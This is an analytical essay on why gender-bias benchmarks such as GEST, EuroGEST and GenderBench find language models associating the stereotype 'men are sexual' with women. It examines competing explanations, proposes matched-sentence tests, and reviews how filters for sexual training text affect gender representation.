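| Phi-4 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
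| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

A low score in the first column can mean that a model usually answered "neither" or that its answers often went against the stereotype. A model that answered "neither" 80% of the time and followed the stereotype in the other 20% would score 0.20. So would a model that never answered "neither", followed the stereotype 60% of the time and went against it 40% of the time.

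A model with a low score can still show stereotypes in other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest score for assigning sentences, but it followed occupational stereotypes more closely than any other model when Pikuliak asked the models to invent characters for various occupations.

The overall scores are almost useless for measuring the stereotype that "men are sexual". If every sentence counts equally, changing all 208 answers about sex from "men" to "women" would lower the overall score by only 2 × 208 / 3,565, or about 0.12. Even Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has the highest score, could have answered "women" in all 208 cases.

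GenderBench's software records how often a model chooses each option for each stereotype, including "men are sexual" (number 15). But neither Pikuliak's paper nor the results report that GenderBench (2025) published in May gives the figures for that stereotype. The figures would need to include all three options. A model that answered "men" to 45% of the questions and "women" to 55% would score −0.10, and so would one that answered "men" to 5%, "women" to 15% and "neither" to the rest, but only the first would regularly assign sentences about sex to a gender.

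### Why questions and likelihoods can disagree

A chatbot can answer a direct question using what it has learned *about* stereotypes. Its training data include surveys, psychology articles and arguments over sexism, from which it can learn that people expect men to talk more about casual sex. The answer "men" may simply repeat that expectation. The table suggests that models distinguish between recognising a stereotype and agreeing with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash usually assigned sentences to the stereotypical gender but rarely agreed with stereotypes when Pikuliak asked about them outright.

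For sentences about sex, "men" may be the right answer. The question of who is *more likely* to say "I like porn" is about averages, and Frankenbach and colleagues found a stronger average sex drive in men. GenderBench would still count the answer as stereotypical. In the version with two people talking, "impossible to tell" is correct however large the average difference is, because one sentence isn't enough to tell which of them spoke. Results from the two questions should therefore not be pooled for this stereotype.

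A likelihood test measures only which wording is more probable, and this depends on how often women and men speak such sentences in the training data, including fiction and advertising. The result reflects patterns of wording more than an opinion. A model could assign a higher probability to "she said" after "I like casual sex" and still answer "men" when asked who is more likely to say it.

Training after the initial stage can widen the difference. Developers can teach a chatbot to choose "neither" when a question looks like a test of prejudice, but this may not change how it writes when nobody has raised the subject. In that case, a neutral answer in GenderBench would be weak evidence that the association had gone. EuroGEST found that instruction tuning does not reliably reduce stereotyping in likelihoods, which is consistent with this.

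The obvious experiment is to run both tests on one model and compare the results for stereotype 15. Both projects included an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, so this would be easy. It is harder with the main commercial chatbots, because their developers generally do not release the probabilities that EuroGEST needs. Researchers can still ask these chatbots trick questions, but according to the GenderBench documentation, such questions may be too artificial to be reliable.

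### Characters in stories

Asking a chatbot to invent a character is closer to ordinary use. The request does not mention gender, and software identifies the character's gender from the pronouns in the answer. If a chatbot responded to "I only wanted to hook up" with a profile of a woman, this would reveal an association between women and casual sex, even though the chatbot was not asked for an opinion about men and women.

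But while translation defaults to the masculine, Pikuliak found that the chatbots wrote more female characters than male ones. For GEST mottoes, the imbalance was largest in Claude 3.5 Haiku and smallest in Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. A majority of women for the sentences about sex might therefore be no larger than the majority for sentences about leadership or strength, so the useful figure is again the difference from the model's own default.

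A strong preference for female characters also limits the stereotype score, just as the masculine default does in translation. This may partly explain why the models that stereotyped more when assigning sentences tended to stereotype less when inventing characters, with a correlation of about −0.64 between the two scores across the 12 models in the table. Twelve models, several from the same companies, are too few to establish a general rule, but one test is clearly a poor substitute for the other.

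Pikuliak says it is unclear which stage of training produces the preference for women. If developers introduced this preference to counteract older biases towards men, it could make a chatbot's sentences about sex look feminine even if the training data did not sexualise women. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version on the same mottoes would help to test this, although base models often follow such requests badly.

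Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Pikuliak used a temperature of 1, which allows considerable variation between answers. *Gender representation in large language models* (2026) tested several languages at different temperatures and concluded that gender associations come from what the model has learned, not from random sampling. It also found that the associations depend on the language, the model and the stereotype, so a result for one chatbot in English may not hold for another chatbot or language.

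This matters more because the models in both projects are now old. EuroGEST covers open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 generation, and GenderBench's results stop at GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0. The companies behind these chatbots have since released several newer generations, trained with different data and methods. Among older models, larger ones stereotyped more, but that is a poor guide to how the newer ones treat sentences about sex.

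## Explanations for a feminine score and how to test them

Pikuliak and colleagues explain the reversed result in one sentence about translation systems. They theorise that the stereotype about men was "overshadowed by the fact that women are often sexualized", and that the systems may have learned to sexualise women instead.

That sentence combines two different claims. "Overshadowed" suggests that the systems learned the stereotype about men but something stronger outweighs it, while "instead" suggests that they never learned it. If the stereotype is only outweighed, a system might start assigning casual sex to men once a developer stops it from sexualising women.

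GEST found feminine scores for sentences about sex, and sexualisation is only one possible reason for them. The paper's discussion section makes the stronger claim that the team "detected significant signs of sexualization of women".

In a December 2023 blog post, Pikuliak pointed to pornography and sex talk written from a male viewpoint as a possible explanation. When a man writes "I want her", he is voicing his own desire, but "her" is the only gendered word because English does not mark the gender of "I". The sentence therefore gives a model evidence that links sex only with a woman. Even a large amount of men's writing about their own desire could leave mostly feminine words next to the sexual ones.

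Slavic languages offer a rough check on this idea. A man who writes "I wanted her" in Slovak uses the masculine verb form *chcel*, so the same kind of writing would contain masculine as well as feminine words, and the reversal should be weaker than in English. It was not weaker: "men are sexual" had an average feminine rank of about 4 in both English and the Slavic languages. However, the Slavic tests used multilingual models, which may apply associations from English text to other languages.

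### An example with invented counts

Suppose a model learns about sex from 1,000 sentences, of which 900 describe someone and 100 voice desire:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person described | 700 | 200 | 900 |
| Person voicing desire | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All sentences | 730 | 270 | 1,000 |

This text contains the male sexuality stereotype, because men voice 70% of the desire. A reader who pays attention to roles would therefore attribute a new sentence such as "I like casual sex" to a man 70% of the time, while one who notices only the topic would go by all 1,000 sentences and choose a man 27% of the time.

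A real system may do some of both. If *w* is the weight it gives to the topic, then:

masculine share = 0.70 × (1 − w) + 0.27 × w = 0.70 − 0.43w

The share falls below half once *w* exceeds 0.20 / 0.43, or about 47%. A system could therefore weight roles slightly more than the topic and still choose a woman more often.

Half is the right dividing line only for a system with no default gender. If a system puts 60% of its other sentences in the masculine, its sentences about sex will look feminine by comparison once fewer than 60% of them are in the masculine, which requires a topic weight of only about 23%.

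The result also depends on how much descriptions outnumber statements of desire. With 100 descriptions instead of 900, in the same proportions, a reader who noticed only the topic would choose a man 46% of the time. The topic would then need about 84% of the weight to bring the share of male choices below half.

Researchers who run a benchmark see only the final score and have to work backwards from it. These three systems would all choose a man for 40% of sentences about wanting sex, even though each learned from text with the same 900 descriptions:

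| System | Desire sentences voiced by men | Weight on topic | Masculine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype outweighed | 70 of 100 | 70% | 40% |
| Stereotype absent | 50 of 100 | 40% | 40% |
| Women voice most of the desire | 40 of 100 | 0% | 40% |

A single score therefore cannot show whether a stereotype is absent or outweighed. It cannot even show that the system associates women with the topic, because the last system produces a feminine score whatever the topic.

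### Whether models keep track of roles

Overshadowing is plausible only if models give limited weight to who does what. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four language models by comparing their representations of pairs of sentences. One example is "The man kissed the woman" and "The woman kissed the man", which have the same structure but opposite roles. People's judgements of similarity reflected whether the roles matched, while the models' overall representations reflected similarity in structure but not in roles.

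Some of the models' attention heads, the components that determine which other words a model draws on when it processes a word, still reliably captured who did what to whom, whatever the sentence structure. Denning and colleagues conclude that language models can work out these roles, but that this information affects their representations less than it affects people's judgements.

This fits the overshadowing explanation, which requires roles to have some influence, but not too much. The evidence is indirect because a model could rely on a few attention heads to predict a word even if those heads barely affect its overall representation of the sentence. The finding is also more relevant to sentences that involve two people, such as "I felt randomly aroused when I saw a sexy body", than to "I like casual sex", which mentions only one person and so has no roles to mix up.

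### The family-word check

The closest test of a topic association in GEST is about family rather than sex. Pikuliak and colleagues took 166 sentences that illustrate stereotypes about men but also contain the word *child*, *children*, *family*, *kid*, *kids* or *partner*. If the systems responded only to the writers' intended meaning, these sentences should have scored like the others about men.

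The table shows the average masculine rates. The last column shows how much of the gap between sentences about men and sentences about women disappeared when family words were present.

| | About men | About women | About men, with family words | Share of gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation systems | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 50% |
| English masked models | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 114% |
| English generative models | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 100% |
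| Slavic masked models | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 74% |

In the English models, sentences about men that contained family words were at least as feminine as the sentences about women. Pikuliak and colleagues describe the levels as similar to those for women in general, but in translation the masculine rate for the family sentences was exactly halfway between the rates for men and women. Sentences about sex had a lower masculine rate in translation (0.73) than the family sentences, so if a topic association explains both results, it would have to be stronger for sex.

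The check makes a topic association more believable, but it compares the 166 sentences with the average for all stereotypes about men, and sentences that mention family may come mostly from one or two of those stereotypes, such as "men are providers". A fairer test would change only the family word, for example by comparing "I worked late to support my family" with "I worked late to support my team".

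Family words can also be real evidence of the speaker's gender. If women write about their children more often than men do, a model that identified every role correctly would still lean feminine on these sentences. The word "partner" is also a problem because a Slovak translation has to use either *partner* (male) or *partnerka* (female), and that choice could affect the gender the model gives the speaker.

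Pikuliak and colleagues mention negation as a similar difficulty. "I did not let my emotions take over" illustrates a stereotype about men, but a model that responds to the word "emotions" may treat it as feminine. Negation could also provide an easy test for statements about sex. "I have always liked casual sex" and "I have never liked casual sex" share a topic but express opposite attitudes. A model that follows the male sexuality stereotype should score the negated version as more feminine, while a model that responds only to the topic should score both about the same.

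### The partner's gender

Sex usually involves a partner, whose gender could affect the gender a system gives the speaker. The system might copy the partner's gender, so that "her" makes a feminine ending more likely elsewhere in the sentence. Or it might default to heterosexual couples, in which case "her" would make a male speaker more likely.

Translation systems do make the heterosexual assumption. In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) ran up to 3,000 generated sentences per language through the Google, Amazon and Microsoft translation services. The sentences were in Spanish, French and Italian, such as *El abogado besó a su novio*, "The lawyer kissed his boyfriend". The Spanish *su* can mean "his" or "her", so a system translating into English has to take the lawyer's gender from *abogado*.

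Amazon was the most accurate system for same-gender couples, but it chose the correct pronoun for only 51% of them, compared with 100% of different-gender couples. The systems often wrote that a female lawyer kissed "his wife" instead of "her wife". With other factors held constant, the odds of a correct pronoun for a same-gender couple were about 20 times lower with "husband" or "wife" than with "fiancé" or "fiancée".

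These systems changed the subject's gender even though the original sentence stated it. GEST's sentences don't state the speaker's gender, so a partner's gender could easily influence which gender a system chooses for the speaker too.

But if the person desired is a woman, the heterosexual assumption makes the speaker a man, which would make the score more masculine. The assumption could produce a feminine score only if the sentences about sex mostly mentioned male partners, and none of the five that Pikuliak and colleagues print mentions the partner's gender. Stewart and Mihalcea tested translation into English, whereas GEST tests translation from English.

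Copying would make a female speaker more likely when the partner is a woman, but there is less evidence for it. Copying is unlikely to explain the Slovak result for "I felt randomly aroused when I saw a sexy body", because the Slovak word for "body", *telo*, is neuter. Researchers could test both possibilities by removing every sentence that mentions a partner's gender and ranking the stereotypes again. If "men are sexual" moved to the masculine side, the partner's gender would be a good explanation.

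Another problem with EuroGEST, which Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, is that the masculine and feminine versions of some sentences about relationships mark the partner's gender. In French, for example, "I slept with my friend" could end in *mon ami* or *mon amie*, and nothing in the sentence would mark the speaker's gender. The two versions differ by one letter, so they would pass EuroGEST's filter for gendered pairs.

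If the translation system assumed a heterosexual couple, the version labelled masculine would contain the female friend, *amie*. A model that associated women with sex might then prefer that version, and EuroGEST would count this as a preference for a male speaker. Such pairs could therefore hide part of a reversal. This might help explain why EuroGEST found a weaker reversal than GEST, but only if the sentences on sex include enough of these pairs.

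### Women's voices in first-person text

Pornographic stories and advertisements for sex chats often have a woman describe her own desires to appeal to a male reader. If women voice most of the first-person desire in the training text, a system could assign "I like casual sex" to a woman because it has correctly learned who usually expresses such desire.

Sexualisation would still be part of the cause, but it would not be outweighing a stereotype about men that the model had learned for such sentences. The female lean of "horny" in GloVe and the findings on song lyrics are only suggestive evidence for this explanation, because neither shows how often women and men express desire.

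Counting male and female speakers is hard in English because "I" does not show the speaker's gender. It is easier in Slavic languages, where some first-person verb forms do. Researchers could search Slovak or Polish web pages for first-person verbs such as *chcel* and *chcela* (Slovak for "wanted") near sexual words, then count the masculine and feminine endings. They would need to compare the share of each with the share for the same verbs in non-sexual text, since men may write more of the text overall.

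Comparing first-person and third-person sentences would also help distinguish between explanations. A model that learned from women's first-person statements might lean feminine on "I felt aroused" but favour "He" over "She" in "___ felt aroused". A topic association should make both results more feminine.

### Flaws in the sentences

The feminine score could also come from the way GEST's writers expressed the stereotype. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined this kind of problem in four older benchmarks. They distinguish the idea a test is meant to measure from the sentences and scores used to measure it. Four of the researchers labelled samples from each benchmark and found that, depending on the benchmark, 0% to 58% of the items had none of the flaws they had identified.

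One of these flaws is combining several stereotypes in the same item. For example, "The laborer managed to convince the clerk to give up because he was stronger" involves beliefs about both jobs and strength. GEST's sentence about a "sexy body" has a similar problem because it combines desire with desirability. If a system attributes that sentence to a woman, the score cannot show which stereotype the choice reflects.

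The phrase "I could not bear to wait until we got home" could also make the score more feminine because it sounds emotional, and being emotional is one of GEST's stereotypes about women. Researchers could test this by comparing the sentence with one about another appetite, such as "We stopped at the bakery and ate the cake there, I could not bear to wait until we got home." If both sentences scored equally feminine, the sexual content would not explain the score.

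GEST's blind ratings do not rule out such effects, because words that sound masculine to people could still be more common around women in a model's training text. Scoring the 208 sentences one by one would show whether most lean feminine or a few strongly feminine ones lower the average.

AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender related language* (2024) describes a test that could help separate the effects of wording from those of meaning. It uses sentences minimally correlated with gender to check whether models still prefer one gender when no familiar stereotype applies. For the stereotype about sex, researchers could use a co-occurrence measure such as PMI to keep only sentences whose individual words do not lean towards women. If the reversal remained, associations with single words would be a poor explanation. But this might leave few sentences to test, since many sexual words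 may lean towards women.

The best check would be to test new sentences. Pikuliak and colleagues suggest that people from different demographic groups could write their own examples of each stereotype. If sentences by many writers all produced a feminine score, flaws in the original 208 sentences would be a very unlikely cause.

### Templates and translation

The template could explain the reversal only if it favoured "she" more in sentences about sex than in the others. A general preference for "she" would lower the masculine rates of all 16 stereotypes and leave their order unchanged.

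That may be happening in GEST, where the reversal was weaker with "the man said" and "the woman said" than with pronouns. A model may associate the noun phrases with news reports and the pronouns with fiction, where people talk about sex differently. Pikuliak and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.87 between templates, but this is calculated across all 16 stereotypes, so a single stereotype could still score as masculine with one template and feminine with another.

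Translation can also distort the score, because the researchers have to discard sentences whose gender their software cannot identify. They had speakers check 180 discarded translations, of which 140 did not mark the speaker's gender, 30 were masculine and 10 were feminine. The masculine share of the gendered translations was 75%, close to the 81% among those the software had classified.

Discarding the sentences is thus unlikely to have changed the overall results much. But the check found only 40 gendered sentences and did not separate them by stereotype. Checking all the discarded translations about sex by hand would be more informative. If the reversal disappeared when researchers added these translations back, or when they used other templates with the same sentences, the method would be the likely cause.

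### What a correlation with another benchmark can validate

Pikuliak and colleagues argue that their scores for individual stereotypes are valid because GEST agrees with WinoBias, an older test of stereotypes about occupations. In WinoBias, a model chooses the pronoun in sentences such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she was helpful." They calculated a stereotype rate for WinoBias the same way as for GEST, and the two rates correlated at 0.95 across the 11 masked models. In their view, the separate scores "must be valid" if they combine into an overall score that predicts another test so well.

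That doesn't follow for "men are sexual". GEST's stereotype rate uses a geometric mean of the masculine rates for nine stereotypes about men, so it depends on the ninth root of the rate for "men are sexual". If that rate doubled in every model, every model's stereotype rate would be multiplied by 2^(1/9), or about 1.08. Multiplying all the stereotype rates by the same number doesn't change their correlation with anything, so the correlation would still be 0.95, even if the doubling moved "men are sexual" from the feminine to the masculine side.

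Models with stronger stereotypes about occupations also tend to have stronger stereotypes in GEST overall, but this may be because larger models learn both more strongly. The correlation is also based on only 11 models, four of them from the XLM family.

WinoBias also has problems. Pikuliak and colleagues used its sentences in which the model needs knowledge of the world to resolve the pronoun. Blodgett and colleagues found that only 22% of the pairs in a sample of these were free of the flaws on their list, compared with 38% for the sentences in which grammar alone can resolve the pronoun.

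*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) shows how much agreement between benchmarks can depend on their content. The researchers compared StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets of stereotypical sentences, using about 20 variants of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. The correlation between the datasets' gender scores was 0.33. It rose to 0.45 after the researchers corrected or removed flawed sentences, and to 0.67 when they also gave equal weight to four kinds of stereotype.

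The agreement varied between those four kinds:

| Kind of stereotype | Correlation between the two benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Personality traits | 0.79 |
| Physical characteristics | 0.51 |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 0.48 |
| Roles and behaviours | 0.30 |

"I only wanted to hook up" would probably count as behaviour, and the benchmarks agreed least on behaviours. But the study tested so few models that each correlation is uncertain, and the true gap in agreement between traits and behaviours could be much smaller. The study did not look at sexuality separately.

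Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also warn that one benchmark can miss a bias that another would find, so a low score doesn't prove fairness. A reversed score calls for the same caution. To validate it, researchers need another measure of beliefs about who wants sex, built from new sentences. Scores on GEST's sentences about desire should agree more closely with that measure than with a measure of desirability.

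### A test with matched sentences

Matched sentences could separate most of these explanations. The idea is to keep the wording nearly the same and vary whether the speaker wants someone, is wanted, or only observes other people. A set could look like this:

| Speaker's role | Sexual | Non-sexual |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | I knew I wanted to sleep with someone at the party. | I knew I wanted to talk to someone at the party. |
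| Is wanted | I knew someone at the party wanted to sleep with me. | I knew someone at the party wanted to talk to me. |
| Observes | I knew two people at the party wanted to sleep together. | I knew two people at the party wanted to talk together. |

"I knew" makes the sentences usable in Slavic languages. In Slovak, "Someone wanted to sleep with me" does not show the speaker's gender, but "I knew" does (*vedel som* for a man, *vedela som* for a woman). The natural Slovak for "I knew I wanted" uses the present tense *chcem*, which is the same for men and women, so each sentence has only one word that marks the speaker's gender.

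For a language model, the score *s* of a sentence could be the natural logarithm of GEST's ratio of "he" to "she", so a higher score is more masculine. The sentences with an observer measure the topic association, because the speaker neither wants sex nor is wanted:

topic effect = s(observes, sexual) − s(observes, non-sexual)

The effect of desire is whatever remains after subtracting this from the gap between the two sentences about wanting:

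desire effect = s(wants, sexual) − s(wants, non-sexual) − topic effect

The desirability effect uses the same formula with the "is wanted" sentences. Comparing each sexual sentence with a non-sexual one removes the model's default gender bias, the template's general bias toward one gender, and any general association between a gender and wanting things or watching other people.

An invented example shows how this distinguishes an outweighed stereotype from an absent one:

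| | Stereotype outweighed | Stereotype absent |
|---|---|---|
| Topic effect | −0.60 | −0.20 |
| Desire effect | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Total gap for wanting sex | −0.20 | −0.20 |

In both models, the ratio of "he" to "she" is about 18% lower for wanting sex than for wanting to talk. A test that used only sentences about wanting would therefore give the same result for both, but the observer sentences show that one model associates desire with men.

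A few variations would cover the other explanations. Researchers could replace "someone" with "a man" or "a woman", compare first-person with third-person sentences, and repeat everything with different templates. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Topic association outweighs the stereotype about men | Feminine topic effect, with a smaller masculine desire effect |
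| Topic association without the stereotype | Feminine topic effect, with a desire effect near zero |
| Women voice most first-person desire | Feminine desire effect in the first person but not in the third, and little topic effect |
| System copies the partner's gender | Speaker more feminine with "a woman" and more masculine with "a man" |
| System assumes heterosexual couples | Speaker more masculine with "a woman" and more feminine with "a man" |
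| GEST's sentences are poor examples | Wanting sex scores masculine in the new sentences but still feminine in GEST |
| Templates or translation distort the score | Effects disappear or change sign with other templates or human translations |

Several of these explanations could be true at once, so measuring the size of each effect matters more than choosing one explanation. For instance, a model might have a topic association and also assume that couples are heterosexual. The scores for the partner sentences would then differ, but their average would still be feminine.

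Sentences in which the speaker is wanted would also help distinguish two explanations. If a model has learned that men desire and women are desired, these sentences should score as more feminine than those with an observer. If it associates women with being desired but doesn't distinguish the person wanting from the person wanted, sentences about wanting and being wanted should score as equally feminine, and both as more feminine than the observer sentences.

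The observer sentences need care, because no sexual topic is perfectly neutral. "I knew two people at the party wanted to sleep together" sounds like gossip, which people may associate with women, and the non-sexual version is less interesting gossip. Contraception is also a problem as a topic, because people often treat it as a woman's responsibility. It would be safer to use many topics, such as editing a sex scene or reading a leaflet about sexual health, and check that they give similar results.

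Sentences about being wanted can suggest harassment, which a model may associate with women for reasons unrelated to desirability. Test writers could include sentences about welcome and unwelcome attention and score the two separately.

Hirota and colleagues' work on image models is a useful precedent. They first tested whether particular features of benchmark photographs were linked to gender. A classifier given only a list of the objects in a photograph predicted the person's gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for one given only the lighting. When they then altered the photographs, hiding objects changed the bias scores, but changing the lighting had little effect.

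The sentence test could include a similar control by changing a detail that should not matter, such as replacing "party" with "dinner". If that changed the scores as much as changing the speaker's role did, the results would be too unstable to interpret. Hirota and colleagues express each shift as a percentage of the original score and leave out scores close to zero, where percentages become unreliable. Scores for sentences about sex may often be close to zero, so a plain difference would work better here.

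The test would need a fairly large number of sets. If the desire effect varied between sets with a standard deviation of 1, then 200 sets would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14 around the average. That would distinguish an effect of 0.40 from zero, but not an effect of 0.10. Several people should write the sets, and researchers should record the predicted patterns before running any models.

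### Testing whether sexualised text is the cause

Even a clear topic effect would not prove that sexualised writing in the training data caused it. To test that, researchers would have to train models on different text and compare the results.

In the invented example, researchers could edit the 900 descriptions so that about 450 are of women and 450 of men, and leave the 100 desire sentences unchanged. A reader who noticed only the topic would then choose a man 52% of the time, because 520 of the 1,000 sentences would involve a man. A reader who paid attention to roles would still choose a man 70% of the time. Any mixture of the two would choose a man more than half the time, so the feminine score should disappear if overshadowing is the right explanation.

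If women's first-person statements are the cause, editing the descriptions should have little effect on the score, and researchers would have to change who voices the desire instead. They could test the two explanations by training a model on each edited version of the text and comparing both with a model trained on the original. The models could be fairly small, since GEST found the reversal in small models as well as large ones.

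Deleting all the sexual text would be less informative, because it would remove men's statements of desire along with the descriptions of women. Filtering out only pornography may not be enough, because mBERT showed a reversal after training on Wikipedia alone. The edits would have to cover ordinary text such as biographies and plot summaries, where changing a pronoun can make a sentence false or unnatural. Training a third model on text with the same number of pronoun changes in non-sexual sentences would test whether the editing itself affects the scores.

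## Reporting the result and choosing a remedy

Few researchers who find a reversed result can afford to train new models to explain it. Most will have to publish the score without knowing its cause, so they should give readers enough detail to judge it. The table lists the details to report, with figures from GEST.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Score for each stereotype | Amazon, Russian: 0.20 for "men are sexual" (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.26), listed with the other 15 |
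| Masculine default | Amazon, Russian: global masculine rate of 0.43 |
| Spread across languages | Amazon, "men are sexual": 0.20 in Russian, 0.91 in Ukrainian |
| Spread across templates | Pythia-12B: feminine rank 2 with "he" and "she", 6 with "man" and "woman" |
| Example sentences | "I only wanted to hook up", with its translation |
| Summary score with and without "men are sexual" | Amazon, Russian: 0.206 and 0.248 |

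Without the separate scores, readers could easily miss a reversed result, as they could with the mixed benchmarks that Pikuliak and colleagues criticise.

The example sentences should be selected at random, since the most striking ones may not be typical. Readers can then see how many are about desire, how many are about casual sex and how many mention someone else's body.

Tests of chatbots also need a count of missing answers. GenderBench records how often its software could not detect which option a chatbot chose. If a chatbot refuses to discuss sentences like "I like porn", most of its missing answers would be for sentences about sex, so researchers should publish this count separately for each stereotype.

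A careless summary of the Amazon result might read:

> Amazon Translate sexualises women, because it believes that they like casual sex more than men do.

A better version would be:

In Russian, Amazon Translate used masculine forms for 20% of GEST's sentences for the stereotype "men are sexual", compared with 43% overall. In Ukrainian, it used them for 91%, but the test does not show why these rates differ.

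The first version presents sexualisation as a finding, though it is only one possible explanation, and treats a choice of word endings as a belief. It also omits the language, although the same system gives a very different result in Ukrainian.

### Why a neutral score does not prove fairness

A score can be neutral because two opposed associations cancel out, one linking women with the topic of sex and the other an equally strong stereotype that men want sex more.

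A model that associates women with sexual topics and men with wanting sex would still treat women and men differently. It would lean towards a woman as the speaker of "I edited the sex scene", which doesn't express the speaker's own desire. If two sentences were on the same sexual topic but the speaker wanted sex in only one, it would lean more towards a man for that one.

According to GenderBench's documentation, a model that answers at random gets a stereotype rate of 0.0, the same as an unbiased model.

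Developers can also lower a bias score without removing the bias. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings. Both greatly reduced the bias as their designers had defined it, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it. For example, a sexual word might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be near other words that were closer to "she" before the bias was reduced.

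### How filters find sexual text

If sexualised text causes the reversal, the obvious remedy is to remove it. Pikuliak suggests filtering pornography and erotica out of training data more aggressively.

The amount of material to remove depends on the collection. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label a million web pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections that draw on it, C4 and FineWeb. The labels separated harmful sexual pages, such as pornography, from neutral ones, such as advice on sexual health.

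| Collection | Harmful sexual pages | Neutral pages about sex |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| C4 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 1.4% |

These percentages are approximate. On an expert-labelled test set, GPT-4o found 87% of the harmful sexual pages, and 89% of its flags were correct. But the set contained only 41 harmful sexual pages, and a few wrong labels per thousand pages would noticeably change the figure for C4.

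Explicit pornography made up 78% of the harmful sexual content in Common Crawl. In the filtered collections, C4 and FineWeb, 52% of the harmful sexual content was subtler, such as racy descriptions of people. A stricter pornography filter could miss much of this subtler content, even though racy descriptions clearly sexualise people.

Developers find sexual text in several ways:

- Address lists block whole websites. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a list of about 3.7 million adult addresses from a collection that schools usually use to control internet access. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) combined a list of 4.6 million domains with a score for suspicious words in the address.
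- Word lists remove any page that contains a listed word. The one behind C4 includes "sex" and "porn", and its authors originally wrote it to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions.
- Classifiers learn from labelled examples and can take context into account. Mendu's team trained one called HarmFormer on pages that GPT-4o had labelled. It found 88% of the harmful sexual pages, and 92% of those it flagged were correct, but this measures agreement with GPT-4o, not with people.

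Erotica is probably harder to filter out than pornography sites. A list of blocked addresses would miss a story on a general fiction site, and a list of blocked words would miss one that avoids crude language.

### What else filters remove

The word list used to filter C4 shows how much text a crude filter can remove. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%) but 21% of the text, probably because a long page is more likely to contain a listed word.

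Dodge and colleagues then sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Of the identities they checked, sexual orientations such as "lesbian" and "gay" were the most likely to trigger removal. The list also removed 42% of the pages that software classified as African American English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that newer collections still often underrepresent and misrepresent African American Language.

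Filters for sexual text also remove a larger share of text about women than about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on Common Crawl text by looking up the people named in it. One filter, which used a list of sexual words, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from postcolonial countries and minorities, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men.

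If the web sexualises women, even a perfect filter would remove more text about women than about men. Some of the difference seems to come from pornography, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women in sentences that the word lists and classifiers flagged. The list would also lower women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%, based on a recalculation from the published counts.

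Quality filters, which keep pages resembling Wikipedia or pages that Reddit users recommend, had a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of mentions of Western men and 33% of mentions of Western women, which would raise women's share of all mentions to about 24.7%. A developer who added a pornography filter and a quality filter at the same time could not tell which had changed the model's gender scores.

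In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not a typical error rate.

Two of the sentences show how a filter could make matters worse. Automated systems flagged one that the students would have kept, about a Black woman in the 1970s singing about sexual gratification. All four filters let through the other, a first-person escort advertisement beginning "I am a young woman". Filtering could therefore remove a description of a woman with desires of her own and keep text in which a woman speaks about sex in order to attract men.

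### Whether filtering changes gender associations

Mendu and colleagues measured what filters remove, as did Stranisci and Hardmeier, but both groups left the effect on trained models to future work. The closest experiment is in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes training two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, with the same settings. One version learned from the full collection of captioned images, and the other from the same collection without the sexual and violent ones.

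The filtered model generally produced less explicit content when people asked for it, but it also generated fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have sexualised women more, and that the filter itself may have been biased.

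To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight to images resembling those the filter had removed. If a classifier judged an image to be four times as likely to come from the unfiltered collection as from the filtered one, the image counted four times in training. With these weights, the changes in "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%. The same method could be useful for text if developers gave more weight to non-sexual writing about women.

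OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), by contrast, reports that the company loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, and added narrower filters for graphic content. An early version of the model still sometimes produced suggestive pictures, especially of women, from harmless prompts, so removing the most explicit images had not been enough to prevent sexualisation.

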